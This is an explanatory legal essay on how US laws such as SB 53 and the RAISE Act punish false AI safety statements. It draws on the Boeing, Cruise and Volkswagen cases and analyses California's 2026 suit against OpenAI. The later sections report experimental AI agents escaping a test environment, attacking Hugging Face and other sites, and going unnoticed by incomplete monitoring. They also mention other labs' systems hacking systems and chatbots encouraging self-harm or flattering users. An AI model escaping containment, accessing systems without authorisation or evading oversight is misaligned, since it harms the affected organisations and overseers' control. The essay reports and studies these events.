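The chat messages were unusually good evidence because they dated the moment when an honest mistake became a deception.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, along with $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors based the penalty on the simulator training costs that the lie had saved Boeing, not on the 346 deaths.

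The suspended charge was meant to keep Boeing honest for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that in May 2024 the department found Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024. Prosecutors then offered to drop the charge. In return, under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing doubled its total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, promised another $444.5 million to the families, and agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

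The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. The law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors, but he wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". It let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, although the government had earlier insisted on an independent monitor. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the families' challenge, and the case ended that June. Boeing was never convicted, and a jury had acquitted a technical pilot who argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's failings.

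### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes within a day, including what happened after the impact. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a 2024 announcement by federal prosecutors in San Francisco, Cruise employees described the crash on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but the part that showed the dragging failed to load. Cruise's written report that afternoon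 also left out the dragging, as did its next report, ten days after the crash.

Cruise did give the regulator the complete video on the day of its first report, so officials could prove the omission by comparing the report with the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. That did not help Cruise, because the regulator required a written account. An AI developer that gave a state its raw test logs with a misleading summary would probably have the same problem.

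Four authorities acted against the company:

| Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The California Public Utilities Commission had ordered Cruise to answer for misleading public comments as well as incomplete information. Cruise first offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. That was the maximum, and according to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise eventually paid it.

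The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, close to what California could seek under SB 53 for two false statements. Losing the permits was far more serious because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in the state without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the suspension three weeks after the crash. According to CBS News, the grounds included that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV added that the omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely".

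Some useful changes followed. Newsday reported that Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars. The company also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on the framework it used to judge its own safety, including the results that would make it expand or cut back its operations. An AI developer's framework contains similar thresholds, but NHTSA had to agree to the metrics Cruise reported, while no state official has to agree to the metrics an AI developer uses. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so there was little time to see whether the new reporting worked.

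### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets emissions limits before they can sell it in the United States. Volkswagen applied for certificates for its "clean diesel" cars from the 2009 model year onward. The cars' software detected the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the cars passed. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that engineers had adopted the software after realising they could not meet the American limits with a car that customers would want.

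Outsiders discovered the excess pollution. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads, and the results appeared in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California regulators retested them in 2015 and found they were still over the limit. The company admitted what it had done only after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

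Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars using false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Two employees went to prison in the United States. In a separate settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, the company agreed to buy back or repair cars and to pay for pollution reduction.

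The scandal also changed how regulators test cars. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it would start testing in conditions they could not predict. It later accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of using undisclosed software that affected emissions, and both companies paid large settlements without admitting they had cheated.

### Did punishing the lie make the product safer?

The sanctions for deception were mostly separate from the measures that dealt with the danger.

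| Company | Response to the deception | Response to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Criminal penalties, payments to airlines and families, compliance programme | Grounding for 20 months in the United States, changes to MCAS, simulator training |
| Cruise | Fines, extra reporting, one of the grounds for suspending its permits | Another ground for suspending its permits, software recall |
| Volkswagen | Criminal penalty, monitor | Refusal to certify new diesels, civil penalties, buybacks and repairs |

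The measures in the right-hand column did the most to protect the public. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States until Boeing had changed MCAS so that a single faulty sensor could no longer trigger it. Boeing's prosecution did not bring about that change, and prosecutors later concluded that the company had not built the anti-fraud programme it had promised them.

Honesty still mattered, because officials took these measures once they knew the facts. The FAA's training group learned how widely MCAS operated only after the Lion Air crash. Penalties for lying are therefore better understood as protecting the information regulators need. They also gave companies a reason to correct the record, as Cruise did with its four older reports.

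The cases give mixed support to the idea that a lie is easier to prove than an unsafe design. Prosecutors did not have to show that MCAS was badly designed or had caused the crashes, and Boeing admitted only that MCAS "may have played a role" in them. NHTSA likewise settled over Cruise's reports while leaving open its investigation of the cars. But the case against Volkswagen began with road tests, which exposed the excess pollution before anyone could prove the lie. The pilot's acquittal and the collapse of the SolarWinds case also show that deception can be hard to prove when nobody confesses.

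These three cases are also a biased sample, because successful lies stay hidden. Two came to light after someone was killed or badly hurt.

Boeing's case shows how honesty can protect a company whose product is dangerous. Its staff told the FAA's airworthiness group that MCAS would operate at low speeds, and the FAA approved the plane, though officials may not have understood what the change meant. In 2021, prosecutors treated this disclosure as a reason not to impose an independent monitor, and they charged Boeing only over what it had hidden from the FAA's training group.

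### Where the comparison with AI fails

Boeing, Cruise and Volkswagen each misled officials who could withhold something the company needed. If Boeing had told the training group the truth, the group might have required simulator training, and Volkswagen could not have sold the cars if it had been truthful. Lying helped the companies because the regulators had standards to apply.

Because SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no such standard and require no approval, a developer has less reason to lie to the state than Volkswagen did. Its reasons would mostly be different, such as keeping a customer who might go to a competitor or avoiding a release delay required by a threshold in its framework.

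Exposing a lie also achieves less under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. When California's DMV learned what Cruise had left out, it took the company's cars off the road. An attorney general who proved that a system card was false could win a penalty, but the model would stay on the market unless the developer withdrew it, the developer's framework required withdrawal, or the state obtained a court order under another law.

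Outsiders would also find it harder to expose a false statement about AI. West Virginia University could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. Researchers can also test an AI model that is on sale, but the developer can usually see their requests and cut off their access. They can't test a model that the company uses only internally.

In other respects, the AI laws go further than the laws used in these cases. The criminal charges against Boeing and Volkswagen required proof of intent, which an attorney general does not need under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Boeing had also been legally required to keep its own safety commitments, and had committed to telling every FAA group about changes to flight controls, its silence would have been a violation even without proof of deception.

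### The case for relying on truthfulness

American securities law is the best-known example of this approach. Since 1933, a company has been able to sell very risky shares to the public as long as it describes the risks honestly. Investors, rather than officials, judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the law punishes companies that mislead them.

Economists argue more generally that punishing lies can be enough to bring out the truth. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed why a seller who is allowed to stay silent but not to lie can end up revealing everything.

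Suppose ten companies sell products with safety scores from 1 to 10, one company at each score. Buyers cannot see the scores, so they assume that a silent company has the average score of 5.5. The companies scoring 6 to 10 therefore gain by publishing their scores. Buyers now know that the silent companies score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the companies scoring 4 and 5 publish as well. For the same reason, the company scoring 3 publishes next, followed by the company scoring 2. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers know that its score is 1.

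The result holds only if buyers know that every company has a score, understand the scores, and care enough to change what they buy, and if publishing has few drawbacks. These conditions are doubtful for catastrophic risk. A developer may not have run a test, few customers choose a chatbot by its biological-weapons results, and publishing details can help attackers. The required transparency report only partly solves the first problem.

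In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied laws that require companies to write and follow their own safety plans, as some food-safety rules do. They argued that this approach suits industries where companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome they want. AI fits that description well, since nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

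There is some evidence that such plans work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those subject to laws of this kind on toxic chemicals, which fourteen states had passed, cut their releases by more than plants elsewhere. But toxic releases are common and companies can count them, so managers could see whether a plan was working. An AI developer can follow its plan for years without learning whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

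Disclosure is also unreliable without a penalty for falsehood. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish estimates of their toxic emissions. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared some of these reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of the figures suggested that companies were not reporting accurately.

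### The case against

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people do not read or cannot use what companies disclose. They think legislators like it because it seems to address a problem without costing the government much or forbidding anything. Their examples are mostly consumer documents such as loan forms and website terms. System cards have readers with more expertise, including rival laboratories, journalists and watchdogs. One careful reader can alert everyone else, but that reader still needs someone with the power to act on the findings.

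Apparent successes can be hard to confirm. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores improved and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues traced the fall in admissions largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. County inspectors also assigned the restaurants' grades, whereas an AI developer assesses itself.

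A company can also satisfy a planning rule with a plan that nobody takes seriously. BP's 2009 plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live there. A federal agency approved the plan before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

The most serious objection is that truthful statements do not protect people who cannot act on them. An investor who reads an honest warning can decide not to invest. The passengers on the Lion Air flight could not have protected themselves by reading about MCAS, though better-informed pilots might have protected them. Someone harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the model or heard of the company that built it. An accurate system card would help that person only if it led someone else to stop the release or strengthen the safeguards.

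## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI test?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tested its most capable models. SB 53 bans some false statements on that subject, but the state sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, which both long predate frontier models.

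### The incident and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on the attack, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French account of the complaint. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

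The complaint also lists incidents at RubyGems, a library of software code, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that agents took data from Australian government websites and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about intrusions.

Other states acted before California did. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's had told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep its test logs, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks sanctions in court. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. It defined the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed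 as of August 6, 2026", according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Specifying the date makes it harder for a company to edit a statement and then dispute what it originally said.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. According to Clubic's account of the complaint, OpenAI first sent a 14-page letter with no documents, then some already public material and some redacted correspondence. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

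Besides enforcing the subpoena, the state can now seek the same records through the lawsuit, because each side in a civil case can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath.

### The two claims

Under the UCL, the state needs to prove only that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The allegedly misleading statements come under "fraudulent", which does not require intent to deceive.

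Under the UCL, a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law. International Business Times UK reports that the state's UCL claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. California's computer-crime statute is an obvious law for the state to rely on, but it punishes people who knowingly gain access, and OpenAI says it did not know. The state would have to argue that continuing to test after warning signs amounted to knowledge.

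The "unfair" part of the UCL may be easier to use. The state could win under it even if everything OpenAI published was accurate. California courts have applied several tests for unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

The nuisance claim does not depend on statements either. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever caused it to stop or to pay to repair the harm. According to International Business Times UK, California says that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online.

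Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond cases like the factory. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's claim against OpenAI avoids that problem because the state blames the company's own testing, not what customers did with a product.

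California's harder task is to show that the danger continues, since a court cannot stop an attack that ended in July. The state can point to 20 September, when an agent left its test environment again and staff took another two hours to intervene. OpenAI announced a pause in training five days later, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to Clubic's summary of the complaint.

The nuisance claim comes closest to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, because a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI could argue that California chose to require disclosure and that a court should not impose a safety standard the state declined to adopt. Bonta could answer that SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

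### Which statements does the state call misleading?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by summarizing what OpenAI allegedly told the public. The table compares those assurances with the facts that the state says contradict them.

| Alleged assurance | What the state says happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. |
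| It monitored its models robustly. | It did not follow agents' written reasoning live during training, although it did so for models that its employees used. |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models. | Agents escaped from an environment that the state calls flawed and exploitable. |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development. | During experiments and training it deliberately left out or removed protections that its public models have. |

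The claim of constant oversight looks like the best claim for the state to challenge, because dated records can disprove it. Clubic lists three warnings from the complaint: someone spotted an agent on the internet on 26 May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and a service failed on 4 July. The state says testing resumed on 7 July without closer monitoring.

According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Its decision in August to extend monitoring to more of its training and evaluation runs also suggests that its earlier monitoring was incomplete. The two sides may therefore argue less about what OpenAI did than about what it had promised.

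OpenAI's exact words will matter, but the introduction to the complaint only paraphrases its assurances. A sentence such as "we continuously monitor our models" could be true of ChatGPT and false of a research test. If it appeared on a page about public products, OpenAI could argue that no reasonable reader would apply it to experiments. That defence would be weak if the sentence appeared in a document about how OpenAI develops models.

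The last row is probably the weakest for the state. Developers often remove safeguards during tests to measure everything a model can do, so a technically informed reader would not be surprised. According to Clubic, the state responds that removing the protections called for stricter isolation, and that OpenAI has admitted the protections could have limited the attack.

The complaint says OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and those warnings help both sides. OpenAI could use them to show that it never hid the danger. But they also support the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable, and a reader who knew about the danger would have had more reason to rely on the company's promises to contain it.

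The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy does not by itself violate the UCL, so the state would normally use the failure as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading or its testing unfair. But the state can use any internal policy this way, including one that OpenAI never put in its SB 53 framework.

### What the state wants from the court

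The state has asked for court orders, civil penalties, the return of money OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement (giving up profits from the misconduct). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge who granted that order would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which SB 53 leaves to each developer.

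The penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, and includes up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. For two defendants, 200 violations each would total $1 million.

The total could be far higher, because courts have some freedom in counting violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications, which came to more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted each copy of a misleading OpenAI document that a Californian received, the number could be very large. If it counted each document once, the penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the court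 orders would matter much more.

Judges setting a UCL penalty consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. That may explain why the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly", although it can win a UCL claim based on deception without proving knowledge.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state had singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have.

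A company cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors had the same problem. That argument is stronger against the nuisance claim, where a judge might ask how other careful developers test similar models. But if every major laboratory had identified the problem, the attack is harder to call unforeseeable. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and the state says the company had already received several warnings by then.

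The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta accused OpenAI of disregarding red flags. Press reports up to then mention no court filing by OpenAI. A defendant in California ordinarily has 30 days to respond after formally receiving a complaint. The likely first step is a demurrer, which argues that the alleged conduct would not be illegal even if it occurred. It could test whether nuisance law covers AI testing, but it probably could not settle whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, because the judge must assume at that stage that the state's factual allegations are true.

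OpenAI could also try to move the case to federal court, although that would be difficult. It could not rely on the rule that lets federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen under that rule. OpenAI would probably have to show that the state's own claims depend on federal law.

### Does the suit use SB 53?

The caption cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. Neither the introduction to the complaint nor the press accounts of the claims mention SB 53. If the state were seeking SB 53's penalty, the caption would almost certainly cite the act. The detailed allegations could still cite it as one of the laws that OpenAI broke, since a UCL claim can be based on violations of laws that the caption doesn't list.

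The Institute for Law & AI expects California to use the UCL in the same way to enforce AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, because AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own.

Bonta does not appear to have explained why he did not sue for SB 53's penalty. At a press conference he compared AI to products such as cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That suggests he preferred to treat OpenAI like any other business. The comparison is imperfect, because cars and toys also have to meet detailed federal safety standards, and AI models do not.

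| | UCL | Public nuisance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a misleading statement | Only for the deception claim | No | Only under the misstatement clause |
| Harm involved | Any | Must affect a considerable number of people | Mostly limited to catastrophic risk |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt, but only for statements |
| Court orders | Yes | Yes | None in the penalty section |
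| Money | Penalties, restitution and disgorgement | Cost of removing the nuisance | Civil penalties |

The state has clearly better remedies under the older laws, because it wants to change how OpenAI tests its models and SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. That explains why the state used the UCL, but it doesn't explain why the state left out SB 53, since a complaint can include claims under both. Bonta's predecessors often combined statutes. In *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General sued under both the UCL and the separate false-advertising law, which has its own penalties. The caption of the OpenAI complaint does not cite the false-advertising law either, so the state seems to have kept this suit narrow.

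**Catastrophic risk** better explains why the state did not sue under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could still argue that OpenAI misdescribed how it manages the risk of a much larger attack, and the complaint mentions threats to power grids and hospitals. But OpenAI would dispute whether an assurance about ordinary test environments concerned catastrophic risk, and the state avoids that dispute by suing under the UCL.

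**The good-faith exemption** also makes SB 53 less attractive. OpenAI could present employees who honestly believed the test environment was secure, and the case would depend on whether that belief was reasonable. The UCL has no equivalent exemption. OpenAI might argue that the state cannot use the UCL to punish a statement that SB 53 exempts, because in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) the California Supreme Court barred plaintiffs from using the UCL against conduct that the legislature has permitted. That argument is probably weak, because the same decision distinguishes permitting an act from merely not banning it, and SB 53 provides only that its own ban does not apply to good-faith statements.

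Timing may also have mattered. SB 53 applies only from January 2026, while the complaint describes assurances going back years. OpenAI published its separate legal framework only weeks before the attack, so an SB 53 claim about the earlier months could become a dispute over which document was binding.

The remaining possibility is that the state lacks **evidence**. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would need to know what the company did inside its test systems, and it says OpenAI has given it very little in response to its subpoena. The state can ask to add an SB 53 claim once it has the records. It would probably want to do so before the case ends, because California courts generally stop a party from suing twice over the same injury.

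Bonta may have had another source of obligations to rely on. He was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, the officials signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The press accounts of the suit do not say that the state relies on this agreement.

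### Suits in Florida and other states

Florida also used general law when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, five months before California's suit. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint names five OpenAI entities and seeks damages, disgorgement, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for defective products, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

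Florida's Attorney General is suing OpenAI, alleging that it falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe although the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the combination of product liability and public nuisance is unusual and could set a precedent. The Attorney General asks the court to stop the practices in Florida and to hold Altman personally liable as founder and chief executive.

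A law like SB 53 would not have helped Florida much, because the act does not count harm to individual chatbot users as a catastrophic risk and has no penalty for executives. Florida's general law lets the state pursue both those harms and the person it considers responsible.

At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. In June, 42 states had also jointly subpoenaed the company for records on its advertising, its treatment of minors and seniors, and its chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Most of these states have no law like SB 53.

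### What the frontier laws add

States can already punish false safety statements under general laws like the UCL. A state that wins under such a law can get court orders as well as money, and does not have to connect the statement to a catastrophe. In California, the misstatement clause may therefore be useful mainly as a second claim, or when a statement deceived only officials and the state can't show that it was likely to mislead the public. The clause would matter much more if a court decided that the UCL doesn't cover assurances about internal research because they are too remote from OpenAI's customers.

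The adherence duty adds more because it reduces what the state must prove. Suppose OpenAI's framework had promised to review every monitoring alert within an hour, and staff had left the alert of 27 June unread for a week. Under SB 53, the state could prove a violation with only the framework and the alert log. Without SB 53, the state would have to show under the UCL that the lapse was unfair, broke some other law, or made a public statement misleading.

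SB 53's reporting duties seem to have helped less than one might expect. They had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, yet Bonta says his office still doesn't know the full extent of the incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may have some of OpenAI's incident reports, but it doesn't have to share them with him. OpenAI could also plausibly say that it had no duty to report most of its 80 or more losses of control, because they fell outside the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

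## Can private parties sue over published frameworks?

A customer, investor or victim cannot sue a developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for failing to follow its framework or lying about it. They may be able to sue under older laws and use the framework as evidence.

### What the two texts leave open

Under SB 53, the state can recover the civil penalty "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". That restriction does not mention court orders, repayment or damages, and SB 53 has no general ban on private suits.

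The omission does not give anyone a right to sue under SB 53 itself. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a private person can sue under a statute only if the legislature clearly intended it. In SB 53, the legislature expressly gave employees who suffer retaliation a right to sue, which suggests that it meant to give that right to nobody else.

New York's legislators were more explicit than California's. Under the New York State Senate's text, the act cannot be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action associated with violations". Another section preserves every right and remedy under existing law. A third, which California's law lacks, lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for an alleged harm. That argument matters mostly in a suit for damages, because the state can win a penalty without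 proving harm. New York's legislators therefore seem to have expected injured people to sue under other laws.

Five of those laws are the most likely to matter.

| Route | Who could use it | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A court order and the return of money |
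| General Business Law section 349 (New York) | Mainly consumers | Materially misleading conduct aimed at consumers, and an injury | A court order, and actual damages or $50, whichever is greater |
| Negligence | People who suffered injury or property damage | Lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Damages |
| Misrepresentation | People who relied on a false statement | At least carelessness about the truth, and a resulting loss | Damages |
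| Federal securities law | People who bought or sold shares | A material falsehood, and under Rule 10b-5 intent or recklessness | Damages |

### Borrowing SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law

Courts let plaintiffs "borrow" a violation of another statute to prove an unlawful practice under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). If a developer skipped a biology test that its framework promised, a private plaintiff could try to borrow that violation of SB 53.

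The California Supreme Court decided two cases on this kind of borrowing on the same day in 2013. In *Rose v. Bank of America*, customers said the bank broke federal rules on disclosing account fees. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under those rules but left state law in place. The court let the UCL claim proceed, reasoning that a plaintiff who borrows a statute is enforcing the UCL, not the statute. Only a clear legislative decision to bar such claims would have blocked the claim.

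*Zhang v. Superior Court* concerned an insurer that had allegedly mishandled a fire claim. The court had held in 1988 that private parties could not sue under the state's insurance-practices act. In *Zhang*, it held that a plaintiff could not get around that ruling by relabelling a violation of the act as a UCL claim, but could sue over the same conduct if it also broke another rule, such as the ban on false advertising.

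SB 53 is closer to the statute in *Rose*. The word "only" in its penalty provision limits who can collect the penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff cannot seek anyway. California's legislature has also expressly prevented borrowing in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which states that nobody may use it as the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision. A developer would argue that the attorney general's exclusive role makes little sense if anyone can bring the same accusation under another law. A court would probably side with the plaintiff, though no court appears to have decided the point.

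Finding a plaintiff is harder. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf, even if they had suffered no loss. Voters then limited private suits to people who had "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers met that requirement by alleging that they bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label. A hospital that chose a model because of the promised biology test could make a similar argument. Someone who used a free chatbot, or paid for one without knowing about the framework, probably could not.

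The remedies are also limited. Under *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a private plaintiff can recover money the defendant took from it but not damages, so the hospital might get back its subscription fees. A court could also order the developer to follow its framework, an order the attorney general cannot obtain under SB 53 alone. But the developer could then remove the promise from its framework, and the order would no longer require the test unless the judge had written it in.

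### New York's section 349

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law bans deceptive practices and lets individuals sue over them. Unlike the UCL, it does not ban unlawful practices, so borrowing violations of other laws is much harder. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), buyers of a furniture-protection plan argued that one of its terms broke a state maintenance-agreement law that private parties could not enforce. The New York Court of Appeals held that breaking that law was not enough for a section 349 claim. A developer that quietly skipped a promised test would therefore not be liable under section 349, though it might be if it misled customers about the test. In December 2025 New York let its attorney general also pursue unfair and abusive practices under the statute, but private plaintiffs still have to prove deception.

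A consumer must show an injury, though not that she relied on the deception. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers said they would not have bought cigarettes if the companies had been honest about addiction. The Court of Appeals held that buying something because of a deception is not in itself an injury, and the smokers had not claimed that the deception raised the price. New York subscribers to an AI model would need evidence that a false safety claim let the developer charge more. Such evidence would be hard to find for a claim about biological weapons, which few subscribers consider when they pay for a chatbot.

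With that evidence, a million subscribers would be owed $50 million at the statutory minimum of $50 each, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. New York's procedural rules bar class actions for minimum damages of this kind, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010) that the bar does not apply in federal court. Subscribers could probably bring a suit of that size against a California company there.

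### Negligence

Someone hurt by an AI system can sue for negligence without showing that anyone lied. She must prove that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused her injury. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep agents off the internet during tests but leaves a connection open, and an agent disables a hospital's computers while a patient is in surgery. If the patient is injured, the framework could help her prove several parts of her case by showing that the developer had foreseen the danger, that a precaution existed, and that the developer thought it worth taking.

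California and New York treat a company's own safety rules differently. In *Grudt v. City of Los Angeles* (1970), a suit over a police shooting, the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have admitted the department's tactical manual as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman was hurt when another patron fell on her in the dark. The opera house's policy was for ushers with flashlights to escort people to their seats, but the New York Court of Appeals held that breaking this policy was not evidence of negligence because it required more than ordinary care. A developer in New York could make the same argument about an unusually strict framework.

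In their findings for the RAISE Act, New York's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". A plaintiff could cite that finding to show that a framework's contents reflect ordinary care in this industry. The finding would help less if the plaintiff relied on a promise that only one developer had made.

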